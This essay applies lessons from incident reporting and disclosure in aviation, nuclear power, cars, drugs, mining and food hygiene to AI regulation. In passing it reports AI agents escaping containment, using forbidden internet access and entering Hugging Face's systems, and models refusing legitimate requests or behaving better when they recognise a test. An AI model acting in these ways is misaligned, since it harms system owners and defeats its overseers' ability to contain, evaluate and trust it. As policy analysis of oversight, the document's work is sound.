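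Many helicopter operators didn't know that their aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners. One changed its procedures as soon as it found out. The National Transportation Safety Board has since recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them and promptly notify everyone involved in each one.

### What Boeing kept from its regulator

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down on the basis of a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Before the first crash, pilots had not been told about MCAS, so they could not report the flaw in its design.

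*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of what Boeing withheld. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after receiving about 600,000 pages of records. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't tell the FAA or its customers about the test, and no rule required it to.

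In 2013, Boeing staff also decided not to emphasise the MCAS software as a new function, because doing so could mean more certification work and pilot training.

The FAA authorises some Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf, and they could have passed on such facts. Four of them knew about the ten-second test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure". Outside evaluators of AI models, unlike these employees, are not employed by the company whose product they assess.

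A clear rule was not always enough either. The approved design of the 737 MAX included an alert for when the two sensors measuring the angle of the aircraft's nose to the airflow gave different readings. Boeing knowingly delivered aircraft on which the alert didn't work. The committee complained in September 2020 that the FAA had still not held Boeing accountable.

An airline crew also left out an important fact. The day before the first crash, different pilots on the same aircraft had regained control by using switches that cut electrical power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not his use of the switches, so the next crew didn't know how the previous one had regained control.

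Congress responded in December 2020 with a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Most of that went to airlines as compensation, and the criminal penalty was $243.6 million.

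### Nuclear power: deadlines, resident inspectors and peer review

Nuclear operators have to report many failures that harm nobody. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, they must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one hour of declaring an emergency, and within four hours of starting a shutdown that the plant's technical rules require. They have eight hours to report any event or condition that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" of systems needed for tasks such as shutting down the reactor or removing heat. The eight-hour rule is a practical definition of a near miss, because it depends on the condition of the safeguards, not on whether anyone was hurt.

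Two exceptions limit the number of reports. A single broken pump doesn't count as a lost safety function if a backup in the same system was working. The operator also doesn't have to report a safety system's activation if it was a planned part of a test, but must report an unplanned activation during a test. During an event, the operator must keep the NRC informed, including about "plant behavior that is not understood".

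The operator then has 60 days to submit a written "licensee event report", which explains the cause and the repair. The NRC publishes these reports so that other plants can learn from them. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed why this matters. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and staff there had misread the symptoms and reduced the emergency cooling, without serious consequences. Nobody properly warned the staff at Three Mile Island about this event. When a valve stuck open there too, they made a similar mistake, and the reactor partially melted down.

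The reporting rules for nuclear power have changed with experience. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) removed the requirement to report events with little or no safety significance. In 2018 the industry's trade group asked the NRC to stop requiring immediate notice of nonemergency events, and the NRC agreed to consider the request in *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021). The one-, four- and eight-hour deadlines for these notices were still in the regulations in July 2026.

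The NRC also has its own inspectors at the plants, typically two at each, according to CNN. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the operator to give them office space and immediate, unrestricted access. They can watch the work and question staff without waiting for the company to report something. "We have found stuff the plants did not find," an NRC employee told CNN, though this is an insider's testimony and doesn't measure how much resident inspectors add.

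In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with other measures, reduce its routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites the industry's improved performance since 2000. Operating plants must still have at least two resident inspectors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates*. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September questioned whether the agency had properly assessed the combined effect of its many reforms on safety and independent oversight. A good safety record may mean that a plant needs less inspection or that inspection has been working, and it is impossible to tell which from the record alone.

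The nuclear industry also has its own confidential system. After Three Mile Island, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include staff from other plants to review and grade each plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that this worked because one company's accident could ruin all the others. At private meetings, chief executives learned how their plants compared, and poor performers faced pressure from colleagues they respected.

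Rees also shows that peer pressure could fail without a regulator behind it. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote the plant's owner a harsh letter about its management, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's earlier reviews were confidential, so people living near the plant had not known about its concerns.

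Even these overlapping checks missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse. In 2001 the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection of the reactor's lid. When workers examined the lid in March 2002, they found that acid had eaten a large hole through the thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the high-pressure coolant. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that its employees had knowingly misled the agency about earlier inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million. The resident inspectors had access to the plant but couldn't examine everything, so the company could still mislead the NRC about what its own inspections had covered.

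### Cars: a late report and a small fine

The United States tightened its rules for cars after tyre failures on Ford Explorers killed more than 200 people. Ford had already been replacing the tyres in other countries, and American law didn't require it to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator. The TREAD Act of 2000 requires manufacturers to report such foreign campaigns and to send the regulator quarterly "early warning" figures, including claims about deaths and injuries, consumer complaints and warranty repairs.

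A manufacturer must submit these figures even if it sees nothing wrong, so it can't avoid reporting by deciding that a fault is harmless. Under a separate rule, it must report a safety defect within five working days, but that period starts only when it determines, or should have determined, that the defect exists.

General Motors took more than a decade to reach that point with an ignition switch. In 2002 an engineer approved the switch although it was weaker than the company's specification. A heavy key ring or a knock could turn it out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and power steering and could stop the airbags from inflating. Drivers complained, but GM's engineers treated the stalling as an inconvenience rather than a safety problem, partly because they didn't realise that the fault affected the airbags. In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch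 without changing its part number, which misled colleagues who later tried to work out why only older cars had the fault.

GM began recalling cars for the faulty switch in February 2014, and the recall eventually covered about 2.6 million cars. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. In May 2014 the company paid a civil penalty of $35 million for reporting the defect late, which was the legal maximum and about two hours of GM's 2013 revenue. The following year GM agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle criminal charges, and admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect from spring 2012. That was nearly 26 times the civil penalty, but it came only after the deaths and a criminal investigation. An executive deciding in 2012 whether to report the defect might well have thought such a large settlement unlikely.

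Congress raised the maximum fine to $105 million in 2015, more than 100 times California's limit for each violation of SB 53.

The regulator had missed the problem too. In 2007 some of its staff proposed investigating why airbags in GM's Chevrolet Cobalt weren't inflating, but the agency decided not to. A police report already in its files had linked one fatal crash to the ignition switch. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2015 that the agency didn't analyse its data well, and that one employee first screened all consumer complaints, about 330 a day. The agency might therefore have taken a long time to look into even an honest and prompt report.

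The early-warning figures can also have large gaps, as they did when Honda left out death and injury claims for 11 years.

### Medicines: most reports never arrive

Drug companies in the United States have 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about an adverse event that is serious and unexpected. They must report it whether or not they believe the drug caused it, and the report doesn't count as an admission that it did. This keeps disputes over cause from delaying the report. But companies can report only the events they learn about, and doctors and patients mostly don't have to report them.

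In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with independent counts of drug reactions. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82 to 98 per cent. If a regulator receives 60 reports of a reaction, the median rate implies about 1,000 cases, and the middle range implies between about 330 and 3,000.

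More recent estimates also vary widely. Miller and colleagues (2020) compared reporting rates in the main American system for vaccine reactions with rates from medical records. The system had captured between 13 and 76 per cent of severe allergic reactions, depending on the vaccine.

Regulators can still learn from incomplete reports by comparing drugs with one another. If liver failure appears in 5 per cent of reports about a new drug (20 of 400) but only 1 per cent of reports about other drugs (1,000 of 100,000), they have a good reason to investigate. The difference doesn't prove that the drug damages the liver, since its patients may already have been sicker. Reports of muscle damage helped to expose the danger of Baycol, a cholesterol drug that Bayer withdrew in 2001, by which time the FDA knew of 31 American deaths associated with it.

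Inspection can find reports that a company has failed to pass on. In 2012 British inspectors found that Roche had not properly assessed about 80,000 reports from an American patient-support programme, including more than 15,000 reports of deaths. Many of the patients had been seriously ill, and a European review prompted by the inspection later concluded that the missing assessments didn't change the balance of benefits and risks for any of the medicines.

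### Which rules would work for AI

Investigators often struggle to explain why an AI model did something, so a duty to report shouldn't depend on first establishing the cause. Neither the rule for medicines nor NHTSA's order on automated driving requires a known cause. Since 2021 the agency has required companies to report certain crashes if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, even if the system wasn't at fault. An AI rule could similarly require developers to report whenever one of their AI agents enters someone else's computer without permission.

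A simple reporting trigger doesn't guarantee an accurate report. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a GM subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging. It later paid a criminal fine of $500,000 for submitting a false report. Investigators need access to the original recordings, which for an AI agent would include its transcripts and network logs.

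Comparing reports statistically, as drug regulators do, could help detect common AI faults such as bad medical advice. It would be less useful for rare and severe failures, because a pattern would appear only after more people had been harmed.

#### Defining a near miss

A near-miss rule for AI could follow the nuclear one and require developers to report any event or condition that might have prevented them from monitoring, containing or shutting down a model. When OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access in late May, containment had already failed. With an eight-hour deadline, an official would have received a report about six weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. An exemption for planned tests wouldn't have applied, because the agents' internet access was not part of the plan.

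The definition is harder to apply to AI. A nuclear plant's licence identifies its safety systems and the conditions in which they must work, but no regulator has approved such a list for a frontier developer, and a developer that wrote its own would have reason to keep it short. Officials could start with events that software can detect without judging why a model acted, such as an agent using a password nobody gave it, reaching a forbidden network address or altering a log. The reviewers in Washington had no comparable standard when they decided that none of the 874 reports was a near collision.

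Such a rule could also produce far too many reports. Homendy cites research estimating that 81 to 87 per cent of collision alerts to air traffic controllers are nuisance alerts, and warns that frequent nuisance alerts can make controllers respond poorly to important ones. An AI regulator could ask for quarterly counts of minor events, as NHTSA does with complaints, and a prompt individual report of each more serious event.

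#### Immunity and anonymity

Immunity is easier to justify for an engineer than for a company. The ASRS protects individuals, who usually gain nothing by breaking a rule and may die if a hazard remains. An AI company can profit from an unsafe shortcut while other people bear the harm. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that reporting works better when the reporter also wants to reduce the risk, or when the law adds an incentive such as a safe harbour.

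A company could still receive limited immunity on terms like a pilot's. It would have to report within ten days, and the protection wouldn't cover deliberate violations or events that caused harm. It would also need a clean record for five years, so a company that lost control of its agents more than 80 times, as California says OpenAI admitted doing, might use up its protection with the first case.

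Anonymity is also harder to provide for AI engineers than for airline pilots. A pilot's report is one of thousands that month, but a detailed account of an unreleased frontier model could come from only a few companies, and perhaps from one team. Even if a neutral body withheld the engineer's name, the employer might still work out who wrote the report. Engineers would therefore have to rely more on legal protection against retaliation than pilots do.

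#### Inspectors and peer review

Qualified inspectors are scarce, but few would be needed because there are so few frontier developers. Two inspectors at each of ten companies would be 20 people, though the government would have to compete with those companies to hire them. METR's recent access at Anthropic somewhat resembles resident inspection, except that Anthropic can end it. An inspector with a legal right of access at OpenAI could have asked on 27 June why staff were letting the test continue.

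Resident inspectors could not read every transcript, since one developer's search alone covered 481 million. They would need to choose their own samples, receive the developer's internal alerts automatically and question the staff who dismissed those alerts. Davis-Besse also had inspectors on site every day, so being on site does not guarantee that inspectors will see the evidence that matters.

Peer review like INPO's looks less promising. When the power companies founded INPO, most had regional monopolies and lost little by showing a neighbour how they ran a plant. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a reviewer from a rival could learn valuable secrets. A serious accident at one developer might bring strict rules for all of them, so they have some common interest in preventing one. But an AI developer can also gain customers from a rival's accident, whereas other nuclear companies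 had little to gain from Three Mile Island.

#### Making someone respond

An AI regulator also needs enough staff to read the reports it receives. Bommasani and colleagues note that the American cybersecurity agency's mandatory incident reporting system could cost billions of dollars over ten years, although they think the benefits probably far exceed that. AI reporting would cover far fewer companies and should cost much less. Older regulators still find staffing difficult. *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called on the NRC to improve how it assesses its workforce needs, as the NRC expects many more applications for advanced reactors.

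Incident reports should reach the people at risk as well as the regulator. Boeing's customers, the TWA crew and the helicopter operators near Washington all lacked information that somebody else had. The NTSB has proposed notifying everyone involved in a close encounter. A similar rule would be useful in AI, and could require a developer to tell the owner of any system its agents enter as soon as the developer identifies the owner.

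The law could also require officials to explain how they respond to a report. The Transportation Department must by law reply to the NTSB's safety recommendations within 90 days and say whether it will adopt them. If California's Office of Emergency Services had to give a similar written answer to each serious AI report, a later investigation could establish which officials had known of a danger and why they had or hadn't acted.

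## Publishing safety results in medicine, mining, pollution control and food

If a safety report is public, customers, investors or journalists might act on it even when officials don't. Governments have made companies publish test results, accident records, emissions and hygiene grades, and researchers have measured what changed. Conduct sometimes improved, but some of the best-known improvements looked smaller or less certain when other researchers checked them. Companies and professionals also improved published figures without improving what those figures were supposed to measure.

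### What drug companies left out of the journals

A drug company testing a new medicine is in much the same position as an AI developer testing a new model. It pays for the tests, sees the results first and earns more if they look good. But before it can sell the drug in the United States, it has to give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. Researchers can compare those results with the articles doctors read in journals.

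Erick Turner, an American psychiatrist, led a comparison of this kind in 2008, covering 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and companies published all but one of those, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) report in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* that journals accurately reported 11 per cent of the other trials. The rest never appeared, or appeared in articles that made the results look better than they were.

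This made the drugs look more effective than they were. Researchers often measure a drug's effect as the average difference in results between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by how much results vary among patients. By that measure, the effect was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's records, so the published effect was about a third too large.

Some companies hid bad results by combining trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* re-examined the same 74 trials and found that 32 had no article of their own, but 23 of those had appeared in articles covering several trials. For most of these 23, the combined articles never gave the trial's own result on the question it was meant to answer. One trial of the drug duloxetine appeared in 44 publications. Somebody who checked only whether a company had published each trial would have missed the problem. An AI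 developer could similarly hide a bad safety result by averaging it with several good ones.

Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones. Six negative trials never appeared. The other two appeared only in a combined article that used a different method for patients who dropped out, which made the result statistically significant. Journal articles overstated the drugs' effect by 0.05, down from 0.10 in the earlier comparison, and the overstatement disappeared when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved.

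The improvement came after governments and journals introduced rules on registering trials and reporting results. Turner and colleagues think those rules played a major part, but they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have produced much of the change anyway. They looked only at whether one class of drug worked, so their results don't show whether companies also became more open about side effects.

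### Committing to a test in advance

Registering a trial means publicly recording its design and the main outcome it will measure before anyone knows the result. This makes it harder to hide a failed trial, or to measure many outcomes and present the most favourable one as the main result. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Leading medical journals later made registration a condition of publication, and in 2007 Congress required it for many trials.

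Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's heart research institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them (57 per cent) found a benefit on the main outcome. All 25 published from 2000 onwards had been, and only 2 (8 per cent) found a benefit.

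Twelve of the registered trials found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after the trial, nearly half of these trials could have reported a success, not far below the earlier rate.

However, every trial after 2000 was registered and none was before, so the study can't separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around that year. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become more involved in running the trials. About 60 per cent of trials used a placebo in both periods, so Kaplan and Irvin could rule out one other explanation, that later trials compared new drugs with better alternatives. They say their study can't prove that registration caused the change.

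AI developers have even more freedom than those researchers had. They can test a model with different instructions, time limits or supporting software, and then report the combination that makes it look safest. A register of safety tests would require a developer to state in advance which version it will test, how hard the testers will try to bring out a dangerous ability, and what score would count as a warning. It would also give readers a complete list of the tests, so they could see which results were missing.

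Registration would be easier to cheat in AI than in medicine, though. A developer can secretly run a test overnight and register it the next morning, once it knows the model will pass, which nobody could do with a trial on 400 patients. Developers also run far too many informal tests to register them all. A register would probably work best for the final tests that support a claim in a system card, with an outside evaluator choosing some of the questions after the developer registers the test.

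### A reporting law with few penalties

The 2007 law also requires the sponsor of a covered trial, the organisation in charge of it, to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov within one year after the trial finishes collecting data on its main outcome. Officials took almost a decade to settle which trials the law covered, and the first deadlines under the clarified rule fell in January 2018.

*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked all 4,209 trials that were due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 40.9 per cent of the trials on time and 63.8 per cent in total. The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but DeVito and colleagues saw no sign of any enforcement action, which they thought might explain the poor compliance. By early 2022 the uncollected fines had passed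 $5 billion, according to a tracker that Turner and colleagues cite.

Compliance is still far from complete. FDA (2026) reported that 29.6 per cent of the trials very likely covered by the law had no results on the site. A 2019 count, which used a different method, put the figure at about 36 per cent. On 30 March the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, counted 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In October the FDA sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

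Sponsors that break the law can also lose federal research grants, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. But when campaigners petitioned the FDA to impose fines, it cited its discretion and refused, agreeing only to publish its preliminary warnings (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

People who know the system well disagree about why results are missing. FDA commissioner Marty Makary says companies suppress unfavourable results "far too often". The lawyers Wicks and Clissold say that in their experience the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who was responsible.

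Organisations with less money at stake often report less, which gives the lawyers' view some support. In France, Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) found that registries had results within three years for 69 per cent of private-sector trials completed in 2021, but only 21 per cent of public-sector ones. In the American data, the US government's own trials had the worst record of any group, with 31.4 per cent reported on time. Yet DeVito and colleagues also found that overdue company trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported. That is the pattern to expect if most companies are well organised and a few deliberately withhold bad results.

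A result missing from the registry isn't always secret, either. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials and found results in the registry for 46 per cent, but published articles for 69 per cent. Similarly, an AI developer might omit a test from its system card but describe it in a research paper months later.

Sponsors seem to comply better when they have a product to protect. The FDA often asks for further studies when it approves a drug. Sponsors completed them for nearly nine out of ten such drugs and published the vast majority of the results, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*. This is an argument for making disclosure a condition of selling an AI model, or at least of getting government contracts, instead of relying on a fine that officials may never impose.

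### When the readers can do something about it

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A few months later, Congress required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in those reports. The mine regulator already published the records on its website, so the law made them more prominent but did not make any new information public.

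In *The Real Effects of Mandated Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2017), Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines whose owners had to follow the new rule with mines whose owners didn't, before and after it took effect. Safety citations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent at the mines covered by the rule, relative to the other mines. Output per hour worked also fell by about 0.9 per cent, which suggests that the covered mines slowed down or put more effort into safety.

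Mine owners report their own injuries, so under-reporting could explain part of the fall in injuries. But citations, which government inspectors issue, fell by nearly as much. A more serious doubt is that officials also tightened enforcement after the explosion. If they concentrated on large listed companies, the inspectors may have caused some of the improvement, rather than the financial reports.

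In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display near the entrance a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Jin and Leslie compared the county with the rest of California in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). They found that inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent, that customers spent more at restaurants with an A, and that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 per cent.

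The last of these findings has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader redid the analysis with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They point out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness there would have fallen anyway. Neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. Customers may still prefer restaurants with better grades, but there is now little reason to think the Los Angeles grades kept people out of hospital.

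Grades can also lose their meaning. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A. An inspector who gives a B can expect an argument with the owner, which an undeserved A would avoid. AI auditors would face similar pressure if they gave each developer a single grade, especially if the developer was paying them.

### Better numbers without better conduct

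In 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the US Congress required large industrial plants to report each year how much of each listed chemical they released. Companies mostly estimated these figures themselves, and the government published them in the Toxics Release Inventory. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

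In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), De Marchi and Hamilton compared the emissions that plants reported with measurements from government air monitors. Large drops in reported emissions didn't always match the measurements. They also checked the first digits of both sets of figures against Benford's law, a pattern in many kinds of natural data in which about 30 per cent of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with 9. People who make up numbers rarely reproduce this pattern. The monitors' readings fitted it, but the plants' figures for lead and nitric acid did not. Rounding and standard estimating formulas can also distort first digits, so this doesn't prove fraud.

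Lori Bennear identified a different problem in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008). A plant had to report a chemical only if it used more than a certain amount, which for some uses was 10,000 pounds a year. A plant that cut its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 could stop reporting, and its releases would seem to have fallen to zero. Bennear estimated that up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts might have come from plants dropping below the thresholds, though those plants had often made real but smaller reductions.

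An AI developer could similarly keep a model just below the computing threshold in the American state laws and not have to publish a report on it, even if the model was nearly as capable as one just above the threshold.

Publishing a measure can also lead people to avoid difficult cases. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on heart bypass surgery, which gave death rates adjusted for how ill the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those two states with similar patients elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. After the report cards appeared, surgeons operated on healthier patients, spending rose, and sicker patients did worse. The paper concluded that the report cards harmed patients overall, at least in the short run.

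The adjustment for illness didn't prevent this, because surgeons know more about their patients than statisticians do. Suppose the formula gives a patient a 5 per cent chance of dying, but the surgeon can see that the real risk is 10 per cent. The operation might still be the patient's best chance but would probably hurt the surgeon's record. The study covers only the first few years, and other researchers reached a more favourable view. Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's adjusted death rate after bypass surgery had fallen by 41 per cent in three years. But hospitals had begun to record more risk factors. Green and Wintfeld found in 1995 that the recorded share of patients with chronic lung disease had more than doubled, which would have made the adjusted rates look better even if nothing else had changed.

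AI developers could respond to a published safety score much as the surgeons did. If the score counted only harmful answers, developers could improve it most easily by making the model refuse more requests, including legitimate ones. Refusing legitimate requests can cause serious problems, as Hugging Face's staff found when leading closed models would not help them investigate a break-in. A fair score would therefore also have to count wrongful refusals.

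Developers could also train a model on questions like those in the test, which would raise its score without making it safer in other situations. A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, much as restaurant staff might clean the kitchen only on the day of an inspection. Unlike the restaurant staff, the AI developer may not intend this or know it is happening.

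### What the tobacco companies' files revealed

Publishing a small amount of information can also delay the release of better information. By 1954 independent researchers had found that smokers died at a much higher rate than nonsmokers, and in 1964 the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer. Two years later, cigarette packets had to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues report that the companies had lobbied for this single line and against stronger warnings. South Dakota had considered requiring a skull and crossbones, but weaker federal rules pre-empted the states' efforts.

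The tobacco companies' own research remained largely hidden until people harmed by smoking, and later state governments, took them to court. The lawsuits exposed internal documents, including one in which an executive wrote that "doubt is our product". In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, and they paid an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years.

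Bommasani and colleagues argue that stronger warnings could have changed smoking habits sooner. This is plausible, but it rests on a historical account with no comparison group. The tobacco case is better evidence about how internal knowledge becomes public. Tobacco companies could dispute independent studies for decades as long as their own findings stayed private. The files that Florida and California want from OpenAI could similarly make an AI company's internal knowledge public. Lawsuits over the July breach began within months, much faster than in the tobacco case, but a court may still take years to decide which files become public.

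### Which of these conditions frontier AI meets

The mining rule, probably the most convincing success, had the advantage that readers could compare simple counts, investors could sell their shares, and government inspectors had produced much of the data. The drug-trial rules worked best where the FDA had a complete record to check against or could withhold an approval. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

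| What helped | Example | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Figures that readers can compare | Citations at each mine | Common for capabilities, but developers run different safety tests |
| Readers who can act | Investors in mining companies | Customers and investors can; people harmed by someone else's AI mostly can't |
| Data from outsiders | Government mine inspectors | A few reviews by METR and government testers; audits in Illinois from 2028 |
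| A complete record of tests | The FDA's files on each drug | None that outsiders can see |
| A serious cost for silence | Refusal to approve a drug | Small state fines, and larger European ones |

Erlei and colleagues surveyed earlier research and found that well-designed disclosure usually improved quality, but results varied widely and most of the evidence came from products that are comparatively simple to regulate. Diners need to know only whether a kitchen is clean, whereas a frontier model can be safe as a writing assistant but dangerous as an agent with access to a company's servers, so no single grade would describe both uses.

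Narrower figures would be more useful. A developer could report how often its agents entered outside systems without permission, along with how many hours they worked. Suppose one company's agents broke in 12 times in 3 million hours, and another's did so 4 times in 200,000 hours. The first company had three times as many break-ins but a lower rate, 4 per million hours compared with 20. Mine regulators similarly divide injuries by hours worked. Developers would still have a reason to undercount incidents or monitor their agents less, so an inspector would have to check the logs.

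Such a figure might influence investors and large business customers, as mine safety records seem to have done. It would do less for other people whose servers an AI agent might attack. Publication helps them mainly if it leads a regulator, a court or the developer's customers to act.

The European Union may come closest to having a record like the FDA's, because its AI Office receives fuller safety reports than developers publish. If the office let researchers compare the two versions, the researchers could find out, as Turner did for antidepressants, how often bad results are left out of public documents. The comparison would miss any test that a developer left out of both versions, so the office would also need to see each developer's test plans before the tests began.
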